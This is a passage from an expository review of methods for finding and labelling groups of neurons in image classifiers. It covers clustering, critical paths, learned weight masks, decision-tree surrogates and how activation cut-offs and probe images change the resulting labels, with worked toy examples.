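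Hod and colleagues give two arguments that redundancy is not the whole explanation. One is that clusters based on weights, which should be less likely to group redundant neurons, did about as well as clusters based on activations. This fits the fully connected MNIST networks, but in the CIFAR-10 networks the activation-based clusters had much higher visualization scores.

The other argument against redundancy comes from CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout or weight penalties, which should contain fewer copies. Many of their results were as good or better. But the paper prints the same numbers for these networks in its ablation and visualization tables, so at least one set must be wrong. Redundancy could therefore still explain the CIFAR-10 visualization scores.

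Hod and colleagues present their method as a way to screen for groups worth studying further. It does not identify what a group does or how groups work together.

### Maps of neurons

One can also map a network's neurons and look for clusters by eye, without fixing the number of groups in advance. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, trained convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Kuzushiji-MNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. They recorded the activations of all 17,280 neurons in each network on 9,984 test images. They then used a program called UMAP to place each neuron on a two-dimensional map, close to neurons that responded similarly to those images.

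They coloured the map by activation on an example image, by class selectivity, and by how specifically ablating the neuron affected one class. Each colouring showed clusters for particular classes, but in different places. In the Fashion-MNIST network, the neurons most selective for a class were not necessarily the most active on an image of that class, and neither set matched the neurons whose ablation affected that class most. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* concludes that no single measure is enough to describe a neuron's role. An analyst who calls a group "the trouser neurons" would therefore have to say which measure the claim is based on.

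The clusters also differed in size. More than twice as many neurons were most selective for trousers as for pullovers, and almost three times as many had their most specific ablation effect on trousers as on pullovers.

Meyes and colleagues also removed a random half of a layer's neurons, repeating this 100 times, to measure how much of the network each class depends on. In the MNIST network, recognition of the digit 7 worsened most and recognition of 3 least. This could be because the network uses more neurons for 7s or because it represents 3s more redundantly, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

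Unlike Hod and colleagues, they did not compare the clusters on their maps with random groups or ablate a whole cluster at once, so the maps are better suited to suggesting groups than to confirming them.

### Clusters that come from the wiring

Neurons can have similar activations for reasons other than learning. For example, the fully connected MNIST network in *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) has ten hidden layers, each with 784 neurons arranged in a 28×28 grid, one for each pixel. After each layer, a rule modelled on Conway's Game of Life adjusts every neuron according to its eight neighbours in the layer's input. The rule stays fixed during training. Roughly, it switches on an inactive neuron if about five neighbours are active, and keeps an active neuron on if about three are.

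Cohen and Gilmore built a graph by linking neurons whose activations were positively correlated. With the rule, about 69% of the strongly correlated pairs were within two pixels of each other, compared with 2% in an otherwise identical network without it. The graph also divided more cleanly into groups, with a modularity of 0.82, compared with 0.50 for the responsive neurons of the network without the rule. Modularity compares the number of links inside groups with the number expected by chance.

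Clustering this network by activation would produce tidy groups, but most of this structure comes from wiring each neuron to a patch of the image rather than from training. On Cohen and Gilmore's measure of how spatially coherent the activity is, the untrained network scored 0.95 and the trained one 0.92. Applying the Game of Life rule directly to the images, with no network, gave 1.00. Replacing that rule with a simple local average produced a graph with even higher modularity, 0.88.

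Training raised the correlation between the deeper layers' activation maps, across networks with different random starting weights, from 0.11 to 0.83. Ordinary networks showed no neuron-by-neuron agreement after training. The higher agreement came with a drop in accuracy from 98.4% to 96.2%.

### Trees of groups for one class

None of these methods describes how groups in one layer feed groups in the next. Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) do this in *NeurFlow* for one class at a time, working backwards from its output neuron. They tested the method on two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet, but not on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

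1. Cut the images that the network assigns to the class into patches of various sizes, and find the 50 patches that activate the current neuron most.
2. Score every neuron in the preceding layer by how much it contributes to the current neuron's activation on those patches, and keep the 16 with the largest scores. The score, called integrated gradients, adds up the effect of raising the earlier neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in small steps.
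3. Repeat the process for each of the neurons kept, back through the layers.
4. Sort each neuron's 50 patches into sets of similar patches, and group neurons in the same layer that have similar sets.
5. Add up the scores between the neurons of two groups to get the strength of the link between the groups.

A neuron whose top patches include both petals and wheels has two sets of patches, so it can belong to two groups. This is an advantage over spectral clustering, which assigns each neuron to exactly one group.

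To check the selection, Cao and colleagues removed the chosen neurons for each of 50 classes and, separately, removed all the other neurons in the layer. They repeated both tests with equal numbers of random neurons. Removing the chosen neurons reduced accuracy far more than removing random ones. In one late layer of GoogLeNet, accuracy on the class fell almost to zero, while removing random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the chosen neurons preserved much more accuracy than keeping only random ones. Results were less stable with 4 or 8 neurons than with 16, and going from 20 to 24 made hardly any difference.

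The tree for "bee" in ResNet50 contained groups that responded to pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. Many images that the network wrongly labelled as bees scored high for petals and green backgrounds. Removing either of those groups changed the prediction, while removing random neurons barely affected it. So even a tree built for a single class includes groups for things that only tend to appear with that class. Calling all of these groups "bee neurons" would hide why the network made these mistakes.

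These tests are better evidence for the method's choice of neurons than for how it groups them. Most neurons in a layer have little to do with bees, so removing almost any subset of the 16 chosen neurons would probably do more damage than removing random ones. A stricter control would divide the same 16 neurons into random groups and check whether removing one of these groups affects images with petals as specifically as removing the petal group does.

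## Groups chosen because the output depends on them

Clusters of neurons often have little to do with any one class. A more direct way to find a group is to search for the neurons that affect the network's answers, as Cao and colleagues did when they built their tree for "bee". In most of these searches, an analyst scores each neuron or weight by its effect on the output, keeps those above a cut-off, removes the rest, and checks that the network still gives the right answers.

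ElAraby, Wolf and Carvalho (2020), in *Identifying Critical Neurons in ANN Architectures using Mixed Integer Programming*, apply the recipe to all classes at once. They give each neuron a score from 0 to 1. A score of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, lower scores subtract more from its weighted sum, and a score of 0 switches it off. They use an optimization program to search for low scores that still let the network classify ten images correctly, one from each class. They then removed the neurons that scored below a cut-off of 0.1 to 0.3, depending on the network. For comparison, they removed equal numbers of random or high-scoring neurons from each layer. The table gives average test accuracy over three networks of each kind.

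| Network | Data | Neurons removed | Accuracy before | Low scores removed | Random neurons removed | High scores removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 43% | 97.9% | 96.6% | 77.1% | 50.0% |
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | 17% | 98.9% | 98.7% | 56.9% | 38.6% |
| LeNet-5 | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 72.2% | 67.7% | 50.1% | 27.5% |
| VGG-16, retrained | CIFAR-10 | 36% | 83.9% | 85.3% | 85.0% | 83.3% |

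In the first three rows, the choice of which neurons to remove clearly matters, although the LeNet-5 results on MNIST varied enormously between networks after removing random or high-scoring neurons. The VGG-16 networks regained almost all their accuracy after one extra pass of training, even without their highest-scoring neurons. Accuracy after retraining is therefore a poor guide to which neurons the original network relied on.

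### Critical paths for one class

Yu, Qin and Chen (2018), in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, search for the neurons that matter to a single class. They took a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and scored every channel in its last six convolutional layers for every class:

score = (average size of the activation on images of the class) × (effect on the class score of a small change in the activation)

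They kept the top 10% of channels in each of these layers (52 of 512). They also kept all the earlier layers, whose channels usually detect colours and edges that every class needs. Together, the channels they kept form the "critical path" for the class.

In the four-neuron digit reader, the second factor is the size of the neuron's weight into "3". On the example 3, neuron B scores 1.0 × 2.0 = 2.0, A and C score 1.0 each, and D scores 0 because it is off. Keeping only B gives 1.0 for "2", 2.0 for "3", −1.0 for "5" and 0.5 for "8", so the prediction is still "3".

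But a typical 2 also activates B at 1.0. With D removed, it gets the same four scores, and the network classifies it as a 3. A group can preserve every correct "3" by making the network predict "3" too often, so the test has to include images of other classes.

The score also ranks neuron A as high as C, even though A cannot change the prediction. And because the formula discards signs, a channel that strongly lowers the network's score for "cat" on pictures of cats counts as much as one that raises it.

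Yu and colleagues tested each path on images of other classes as well as its own. Without retraining, the ten paths accepted an average of 98.6% of images from their own class and wrongly accepted 11.0% of images from other classes. The path for cats had the lowest acceptance rate for its own class, at 95%. Accuracy could collapse when fewer than 10% of the channels were kept.

On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, an 11% false-positive rate would mean 990 wrong acceptances for an average class, alongside 986 correct ones, because there are nine times as many images of other classes. About half of the accepted images would therefore belong to another class. The researchers also set the output layer's biases to zero, because the old values no longer suited the smaller network. The paths are therefore fairly good detectors made from the original weights, but they do not reproduce the original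 network's behaviour. The paper does not compare the paths with random channels or test whether removing a path stops the network from recognising its class.

### Learning which weights to keep

Two classes can use the same neuron through different weights. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, therefore select weights instead of neurons. They train a network in the usual way and freeze its weights. Each weight *i* then gets an adjustable number *l*ᵢ, which sets the chance of keeping it:

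probability of keeping weight *i* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*l*ᵢ))

Every probability starts at 0.9. At each step, the program draws a random mask of ones and zeros with these probabilities and multiplies each weight by its one or zero. It then adjusts the numbers *l*ᵢ to reduce the following loss:

loss = classification error on the target task + α × (sum of all *l*ᵢ)

The second term pushes every *l*ᵢ down equally, so a weight survives only if the target task depends on it enough to offset that push. A draw of one or zero has no slope for training to follow, so the program uses the slope of a smooth approximation. At the end, the program keeps the weights with a probability above 0.5 and removes the others. The mask contains only ones and zeros because values in between could rescale the weights and change what the network computes.

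If α is too small, the mask keeps weights the task doesn't need, which makes different tasks seem to share more weights than they do, and if it is too large, the mask loses essential weights. Csordás and colleagues increase α on the full task until performance starts to drop, then reduce it slightly until the masked network performs adequately, for example at over 95% of its original level.

On CIFAR-10, the researchers trained one mask on all ten classes and ten more masks that each left out one class. The other nine classes can do without the weights that disappear when airplanes are left out. They applied the mask trained on all ten classes to the output layer, so the network kept its connections to the airplane output.

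In a small convolutional network, removing the weights exclusive to one class lowered accuracy on that class by 40 to 60 percentage points, while accuracy on the other classes fell little. The drops were smaller in a network trained without dropout, and reached almost 100% in a 110-layer ResNet. Without the weights exclusive to airplanes, the network tended to mistake airplanes for birds and ships, which also often have a blue background. Removing the weights exclusive to cats improved accuracy on dogs, and vice versa.

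The network was bound to keep recognizing the other nine classes, since the mask was trained on their images. The result is informative because it shows that the network can recognize them without weights it needs for the tenth class. The size of the drop is harder to interpret. Lowering the "airplane" score on images of other classes also reduces the classification error, so training may have removed some weights precisely because they supported airplanes.

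A mask can also miss redundant weights. In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained fully connected networks to add two separate pairs of numbers and found a mask for each pair. They then removed the hidden-layer weights in one pair's mask, leaving the input and output layers whole. The networks still got about 90% of the answers right for both pairs. The hidden weights in the mask were sufficient to add that pair, but the network had others that could also do it.

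### Reading groups off a decision tree

Another approach is to replace part of the network with something easier to read. In *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2022) kept the convolutional layers of a LeNet5 trained on MNIST and trained a decision tree to replace the remaining layers. The convolutional layers end in 800 neurons, counting each position in a channel's map separately.

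At each branching point, the tree computes a weighted sum of some of the activations. It sends the image right if the sum is at least zero and left otherwise, until the image reaches a leaf labelled with a digit. A penalty during training drives most of the weights to zero. The chosen tree had 13 branching points and 14 leaves, and did not use 295 of the 800 neurons. It misclassified 1.67% of the test images, compared with 0.61% for the network.

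ReLU activations are never negative, and the constants in this tree are close to zero, so switching off every neuron with a negative weight at a branching point sends all images to the right. For example, a tree for the digit reader might separate 2s from 3s using the sum B − 2D, where B and D are the activations of two neurons and "3" is on the right. A typical 2 activates both neurons at 1.0, so the sum is −1 and the image goes left. Switching D off raises the sum to 1.0, so the image goes right and the tree classifies it as a 3.

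The digit reader also classifies it as a 3, as the example with only B showed. But a mask that works in the tree can fail in the digit reader. In the tree, switching B off and raising D to 0.1 sends the example 3 down the left branch, to "2". In the digit reader, the same change gives scores of 0.2 for "2", 1.9 for "3", 2.55 for "5" and 2.0 for "8", so it predicts "5".

Hada and colleagues tested their masks in the original network, with its weights unchanged, on all the training and test images. To force a digit, they followed the path from the top of the tree to that digit's leaf and switched off every neuron that could divert an image from it. To forbid a digit, they switched off every neuron that could send an image to its leaf from the branching point just above. They also made the network classify one digit as another where the two shared a branching point, as 4 and 9 do. Each mask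 needed only about 40 neurons.

Forcing worked for every digit. Forbidding a digit also worked well, but some images kept the forbidden label. Turning one digit into another occasionally also affected images of other digits. The masks worked almost as well on the test images as on the training images.

Making the network label every image a 3 is the less informative test. It mostly involves silencing the evidence for the other nine digits, so the mask need not include the neurons the network uses to recognize a 3. Preventing the network from predicting 3 without changing how it classifies the other digits is a stricter test, because the chosen neurons have to matter to 3s in particular.

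Hada and colleagues say it is fair to criticize such methods for explaining only the tree, but reply that their masks also work in the network. That result supports the groups they tested, but not every detail of the tree. On the error rates above, the tree misclassifies 167 test images and the network 61, so the two must disagree on at least 106.

In a separate control on an ImageNet network, they reversibly mixed all the activations before training the tree. A sparse tree trained on these mixtures misclassified 11.3% of test images, compared with 7.9% for the tree they had chosen for the unmixed neurons. Small groups of neurons therefore seem to carry class information more efficiently than small groups of arbitrary mixtures.

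### Neurons as reasons

*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* treats each neuron as evidence for or against statements such as "this image shows a 3". The calculation starts with 1,024 test images, all equally likely, and multiplies the probability of each by *e* to the power of the neuron's activation on it (then rescales so that the total is 1). The images that activate the neuron thus become more likely. The strength of the reason is half the logarithm of the factor by which the odds of a 3 have changed, which simplifies to:

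strength = ½ ln(average of e^activation over the 3s / average of e^activation over the other digits)

A neuron has a strength of ½ ln(e²) = 1.0 for "3" if its activation is 2.0 on every 3 and zero on every other digit. If those activations are swapped, its strength is −1.0. The same neuron can also count for other statements, such as "this is a 3 or an 8". For a group, the formula uses the sum of the neurons' activations on each image. This sum ignores the weights that connect the neurons to the next layer.

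The formula uses only activations and labels, so the strength is a descriptive score. If neuron A in the digit reader has an activation of 2.0 on every 3, it gets a strength of 1.0 despite having no influence on the prediction. The decision tree also learns from activations and correct labels alone. With both methods, researchers have to change the chosen neurons in the network to see how they affect its output.

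The tests used a LeNet with 128 neurons in its hidden linear layer. To flip a prediction to a chosen digit, the researchers took images of other digits and picked the 20 neurons that counted most strongly for the chosen one. They set each neuron to *m* − 5*a*, where *m* is its average activation and *a* its activation on the current image. This succeeded about 60% of the time, except for 3, 4 and 9. Switching each prediction to a random wrong digit would have produced the chosen one about 11% of the time, since there are nine wrong digits.

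Flipping a prediction away from the correct digit nearly always worked, but this is much easier because any wrong answer counts as a success. Drastically changing 20 random neurons might also have worked, but the paper does not report that comparison.

The changes are drastic enough to move a neuron with an average activation of 0.5 from its current value of 2.0 to −9.5. The success rates therefore show that the neurons can steer the prediction when their activations change this much, but not how much they contribute at their usual values.

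Adding a loss term that rewards each output neuron for counting strongly for its own digit raised the method's success rate to between 60% and 80% for all ten digits. A different term raised it to well above 90% for every digit except 2, with almost no change in accuracy. But these figures are for networks trained to suit the method. The groups are also specific to one network, since three LeNets with different random starting weights had different neurons counting for "3".

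### Finding a classifier or building one

A search for a small group of neurons that preserves the right prediction may build a new classifier out of the network's parts instead of finding the one the network uses. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes an extreme case, in which researchers reached 65.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 just by learning which weights to keep in networks with random, untrained weights. The search must have created the classifier, because the original networks had none to find.

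Removing some neurons from a trained network can activate others. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum is P − 2Q, where P and Q are the activations of two other neurons and both equal 1.0. The sum is −1.0, so the neuron is off. Removing Q raises the sum to 1.0 and switches the neuron on, and the search may then keep it as part of the explanation.

In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) measured how often the selected neurons had been inactive in the original network, using a VGG-16 and 1,000 ImageNet images. They wrote a deliberately bad search that repeatedly removed the active neurons with the least influence on the output and never removed inactive ones. When 10% of the neurons remained, about 69% of them had been inactive in the original network. The figure was about 8% for a published method that learns an adjustable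 gate for each neuron, and higher when the gates started at random values.

As a remedy, Khakzar and colleagues score neurons by their contribution in the intact network, for example activation times gradient. Every inactive neuron scores zero, so the search cannot activate such neurons and then count them as important. But this also excludes neurons that matter because they stay off. Neuron D in the digit reader would never be selected for "3", although switching it on can make another digit score higher than "3".

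Several checks can help tell whether a search has found a classifier or built one. Keeping the weights fixed prevents the network from relearning the task, which the VGG-16 networks did after losing their high-scoring neurons. But a search can still build a classifier from fixed weights, as happened with the random networks. *Break It Down* (2023) therefore repeats its mask search on untrained networks. If the search did equally well there, its success on the trained network would show nothing about what that network had learned.

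To check whether their masks changed the computation, Csordás and colleagues masked only the early layers or only the late ones. If a mask had built a new classifier, the masked layers should no longer work with the unmasked ones. Performance fell only slightly in almost every case, including on CIFAR-10. Two masks trained separately for the same pair of CIFAR-10 classes overlapped by 93% on average. This shows that the search is stable, but doesn't rule out that it builds the same new classifier every time.

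Another check is to test the group on held-out images, and the most useful are those on which a shortcut would give a different answer. The paper *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* gives an example from language models, testing the pruning method from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). The task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The search for groups used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a group could also succeed by avoiding the pronoun that fits the second person. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the groups gave it a probability near zero. If nearly all the trucks used to find a truck group were on roads, the equivalent test would use trucks on grass or water.

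An explanation should also predict how removing a group affects other classes. If a group detects blue backgrounds, removing it should reduce accuracy on airplanes and ships but not on frogs. The airplane errors in the mask experiment fit this kind of explanation, but the researchers noticed the pattern afterwards. The evidence would be stronger if they had predicted the pattern first and then tested it on new images.

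Finally, the group should reproduce the network's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Its predictions have to be compared with the network's image by image, because two classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on as many as 20% of images. Even overall error rates can reveal a mismatch. A CIFAR-10 network with 90% accuracy wrongly assigns to each class an average of 1.1% of the images from other classes, about a tenth of the rate for the critical paths.

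## How cut-offs create or change a group

Before testing a group, the analyst has to decide which neurons belong to it. This takes at least one cut-off, because activations, similarities and effects are all matters of degree. The analyst chooses how strongly a neuron must respond to be considered active, how many images of a class must agree, how many clusters to form, or how large an effect must be to count. Any of these choices can change the result. For example, Filan and colleagues' MNIST networks all failed the shuffle test when divided into two groups, but all passed when divided into seven.

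### One neuron, two labels

Suppose a probe dataset has 1,000 images, 100 of each digit. A neuron has an activation of 1.0 on every 1, 4.0 on twenty of the 7s (say, those with a bar through the stem), and zero on everything else. Its average activation is 1.0 on 1s and 0.8 on 7s, so by average activation it is a "1 neuron". The table shows the result if the analyst counts each image as active or inactive instead of averaging.

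| Images that count as active | Active 1s | Active 7s | Overlap with "1" | Overlap with "7" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation above 0 | 100 | 20 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Top 5% of images | 30 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Top 2% of images | 0 | 20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Activation above 2 | 0 | 20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

Changing the cut-off from the top 5% to the top 2% changes a neuron's label from 1 to 7. If a layer had thirty neurons like this, an analyst using the 5% cut-off could report a group of thirty 1 neurons, while an analyst using the 2% cut-off could report a group of thirty 7 neurons.

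A cut-off on the effect of removing a neuron can also change which groups the neuron belongs to. Suppose removing it lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points on 1s and by 12 on 7s. With a cut-off of 10 points, the neuron belongs only to the 7 group. With a cut-off of 2 points it belongs to both groups, and with a cut-off of 15 it belongs to neither.

The cut-off that gives the highest overlap here is zero, but with that cut-off the label "1" leaves out the images that the neuron responds to most strongly.

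### Labels that change with strength

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, studied this problem in scene classifiers. They built on a method that describes a neuron with a short logical formula, such as "street OR car", chosen for its overlap with the image regions where the neuron is active. Researchers usually count only the top 0.5% of activations as active. For 100 neurons, the study lowered this cut-off in steps until it included the top 50%. As the range widened, more of the labels were colours and fewer were objects. Starting from the weakest activations instead gave a different mix of labels, even for ranges of the same size.

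They interpret this to mean that neurons recognise different things at different activation strengths. A wider activation range also covers more of each picture, which could favour labels for large things. They reject this explanation because colours and objects cover similar areas on average, yet one kind of label became more common and the other less common.

That argument rules out one artefact but not others. If the labels reflect what a neuron has learned, they should disappear in an untrained network. La Rosa and colleagues tested this, and every activation range still got labels such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey". They call these default labels, which the search produces when activations are random. They then used a clustering algorithm to divide each neuron's activations in a trained ResNet18 into five ranges.

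| Range of activations | Neurons with a default label | Average overlap of the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 93% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1% | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0% | 0.10 |
| 5 (strongest) | 0% | 0.09 |

The shift towards colours at low cut-offs is therefore probably an artefact, at least in large part. The labels for the three strongest ranges are better evidence for the researchers' interpretation, since untrained networks don't produce them. The overlap scores are misleading because they are highest where the labels are least meaningful, so an analyst who chose the cut-off by overlap would end up with the defaults.

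Weak activations can still matter to the network. Masking the activations in the weakest range changed 9.7% of predictions, compared with 11.6% to 13.8% for each of the other four ranges. La Rosa and colleagues conclude that the network uses the whole range of activations, though they did not compare these results with masking equal numbers of random activations. The results show that the activations affect predictions, but do not show that their labels are right.

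The choice of range also affects how many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. Mu and Andreas had earlier put the share at 31%, using only the strongest activations. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons across all five ranges and got about 85%, though they warn that such judgements are subjective. A neuron with five labels instead of one also has more chances to look inconsistent. Using ten or fifteen ranges added little, since fewer than 30% of the resulting labels were new.

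### Where a neuron's effect lies

A high cut-off would be easier to defend if a neuron had most of its effect on the images that activate it most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this on ImageNet by setting each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time. For every image, they measured the change in accuracy and in loss, each as a share of the network's total, and averaged the two. They then ranked the images by how strongly each activated the channel and added up the sizes of the effects, whether helpful or harmful.

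| Images included, starting with the strongest | Share of the total effect, all layers | Share of the total effect, last block |
|---|---|---|
| 15 images (0.03%) | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 100 images (0.2%) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

The top 2% of images account for about 10% of the channel's effect on the output, five times their proportional share, so strong activations matter more. But a description based only on those images leaves out the other 90%. In the 1-or-7 example, if the effect is proportional to the activation, the twenty 7s account for 80/180 of it, or 44%, and the hundred 1s for the rest.

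Oikarinen and Weng also found a real neuron that behaves like the 1-or-7 neuron. Neuron 136 in the last block responds strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. Methods that look only at the images that activate a neuron most miss the dogs. This practice is still common. Ji and colleagues, for instance, begin by selecting images with consistently high activation.

### How many images must agree

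In Geng and colleagues' class patterns, the cut-off is the level of agreement required of each neuron. The table shows their results on the 10,000 MNIST test images, totalled over all ten digits.

| Agreement level | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9,749 | 208 |
| 99% | 7,815 | 24 |
| 95% | 2,924 | 1 |
| 90% | 778 | 0 |

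Lowering the agreement level makes a pattern stricter, and the exceptions for individual neurons add up. At 90% agreement, fewer than 8% of test images follow the whole pattern for their digit.

The same agreement level is also stricter for some digits than for others. At 90% agreement, 144 of the 1,028 images of 7s follow their pattern, but only 24 of the 892 images of 5s do. A slightly different level could have let just as many 5s follow their pattern, so the difference doesn't by itself show that the network represents 7s more consistently.

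The best level depends on the purpose. Full agreement gives a pattern that fits nearly all images of a digit but also some images of other digits, while 90% gives one that fits only a small minority of the digit's images and none of other digits. Of the four levels, 99% may be the best compromise on MNIST, but that does not apply to other networks. The CIFAR-10 network had no pattern at full agreement, so Geng and colleagues used 99%, 95% and 90% there.

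### Fixed fractions of the maximum

Concept induction searches for a logical description that fits the images that activate a neuron but not those that leave it inactive. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) applied it to a layer of 64 neurons in a scene classifier, with about two million candidate classes drawn from Wikipedia. An image was a positive example if its activation was at least 80% of the neuron's maximum and a negative example if it was at most 20%, and they excluded images in between. To check a label, they searched the web for pictures of it and counted the label as confirmed if at least 80% of them activated the neuron to 80% of its maximum. They describe these values as ad hoc.

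Similar cut-offs remain in use. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, kept the 80% and 20% cut-offs for a different network and dataset. Das and Hitzler (2026), in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, used 60% and 20% for music recordings, and confirmed a label if half of the matching recordings reached the 60% cut-off. They call such cut-offs heuristic.

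In the 1-or-7 example, the maximum activation is 4.0, so the cut-offs at 60% and 20% of it are 2.4 and 0.8. The twenty 7s are positive examples, and the hundred 1s, at 1.0, fall between the cut-offs and are left out of the analysis. Because both cut-offs depend on the maximum, adding a single odd image with an activation of 10 would raise them to 6 and 2. That image would then be the only positive example, the 7s would be left out, and the 1s would become negative examples.

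Extreme cut-offs can also inflate the score that ranks the labels. Dalal and colleagues used coverage, the fraction of the remaining images that a label sorts correctly. The original 1-or-7 example leaves 20 positive images and 880 negative ones, so a label that applies to none of the 900 images still gets 880 right, a coverage of 0.98. Coverage was above 0.96 for every active neuron in the 2023 study, but this is weak evidence for the labels if few images reached the 80% mark.

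That study's confirmed labels have a more basic problem. Neuron 1, labelled "cross walk", had a maximum of 10.90, so the 80% mark is 8.72. Reportedly, 91% of 47 new crosswalk pictures reached it, but their median activation was only 4.13, which would put at least half of them below the mark. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024), a follow-up, lists the same percentages for several neurons under a cut-off of zero, which is probably what the original experiment used. "Confirmed" would then mean only that most pictures of the thing activate the neuron at all. The figures in Sen Sarma and colleagues' study seem to have the same problem. For one "snowy mountain" neuron, 53% of other pictures supposedly reached the mark, although their median activation was 0.23 and the median for snowy mountains was 5.99.

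The follow-up also shows how much the cut-off matters. Neuron 43, labelled "central reservation" (the strip between two carriageways), had an activation above zero on 85% of pictures without one. With cut-offs at 20%, 40% and 60% of the maximum activation, this fell to 58%, 20% and 3%. But a higher cut-off also excludes pictures that show the labelled object, and the paper reports the share excluded only for a cut-off of zero. For neuron 1, the median activation on crosswalk pictures was 38% of the maximum, so a cut-off at 40% would have excluded at least half of those pictures.

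The same paper forms groups of neurons with related labels and counts a group as active when all its neurons are. Neuron 22 alone was active on 99% of skyscraper pictures and 55% of others. For a group of four neurons, the rates were 80.6% and 13.1%. The group is a much better detector, but the paper kept only groups that were active on more than 80% of the pictures of their label, so it qualified by less than a percentage point.

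Sen Sarma and colleagues confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons using an 80% cut-off. Four of the 32 met it exactly, with 64 of 80 pictures, so one fewer picture each would have left 28 confirmed labels. On the pictures held back for a final test, about 20 per label, five of the 32 fell below 80%. Comparisons between methods can also depend on the cut-off. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) used the same 80% cut-off to compare sources of labels, and confirmed 27 labels from GPT-4 and 8 from CLIP-Dissect, an automatic labelling method.

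### Remedies and their costs

For ReLU neurons, zero is the most natural cut-off, because the network applies it too. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) uses it to define where a neuron is active in a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's activations using a few active units at a time. But a neuron can be active by this standard on most images of almost any kind, as neuron 43 shows. The problem is worse for a convolutional channel, because its average is above zero if even one position in its map is. Zero has no special status in layers without a ReLU.

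Another remedy is to try many cut-offs and report the range over which the label stays the same. This takes more computation, and which label has the longer range may depend on how the range is measured. For the 1-or-7 neuron, "1" has the higher overlap for cut-offs from 0 to 1.0 and "7" for cut-offs from 1.0 to 4.0, so "7" looks more stable. If the range is measured by the percentage of images that count as active, "7" has the higher overlap only up to 4% and "1" from 4% to 12%, the largest share of images that can count as active, so "1" looks more stable. Reporting both labels with their ranges is more informative than choosing the one with the longer range.

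*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), a study of language models, gives each concept its own range of activations, centred on the neuron's average activation for that concept. The width of the range is a chosen number of standard deviations, so the method replaces one cut-off with another. The method also assumes that the activations for a concept roughly follow a bell curve. In the example, the 7s have an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.6. A range of one standard deviation on either side runs from −0.8 to 2.4, which includes all the 1s and leaves out the twenty 7s that activate the neuron.

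Analysts can also choose the cut-off on one set of images and report results on another. This would have caught the five labels that fell below 80% on new images. Splitting the images leaves fewer for each step, which matters when a neuron responds to only twenty. It also cannot show that the cut-off was sensible, since a random half of the 1-or-7 images would give the same two answers as the whole set.

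Some scores need no cut-off on activations. One is correlation, which passed both label tests. The example neuron has a correlation of 0.44 with "1", 0.33 with "7", and 0.58 with "1 or 7". The combined label scores highest, but the score doesn't show that the neuron responds weakly to one digit and strongly to only some images of the other. Correlation also gives large activations more weight. If the twenty 7s had an activation of 6.0 instead of 4.0, "7" would have a higher correlation than "1". And anyone who wants a list of "1 neurons" still has to choose a cut-off for the correlation.

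Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations retain more detail. They predict a neuron's activation as a weighted sum of concepts:

predicted activation = w₁ × P(concept 1) + w₂ × P(concept 2) + …

Here P is the probability that the concept is present in the image, taken from labels or estimated by another model. The method fits the weights on 70% of the images, uses 10% to decide when to stop adding concepts, and tests the result on the remaining 20%. With only digit labels, the formula for the example neuron is 1.0 × "1" + 0.8 × "7", which predicts 0.8 for every 7, although no 7 produces that activation. Adding a label for barred 7s allows an exact formula, 1.0 × "1" + 4.0 × "barred 7". The quality of the explanation therefore depends on which concepts are available.

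The method also has cut-offs, but not on activations. It allows at most ten concepts, and adds one only if the correlation improves by more than 0.02. On a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.50 with the real activations, compared with 0.23 for CLIP-Dissect. In the last block of ResNet-50, Oikarinen and Weng also replaced the real activations with the predicted ones. On a scale where using the neuron's average activation scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1, linear explanations averaged 0.07. This was more than three times the best earlier result, but it leaves most of a typical neuron's effect unexplained.

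## How the choice of images changes the account

Changing the images can change a neuron's label, just as changing the cut-off alone did for the 1-or-7 neuron. The training dataset shapes what the neurons compute, and the probe dataset determines how much of that an analyst can see. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, both datasets usually come from the same collection, so it is easy to forget that a label may hold only for that collection.

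### One network, two probe datasets

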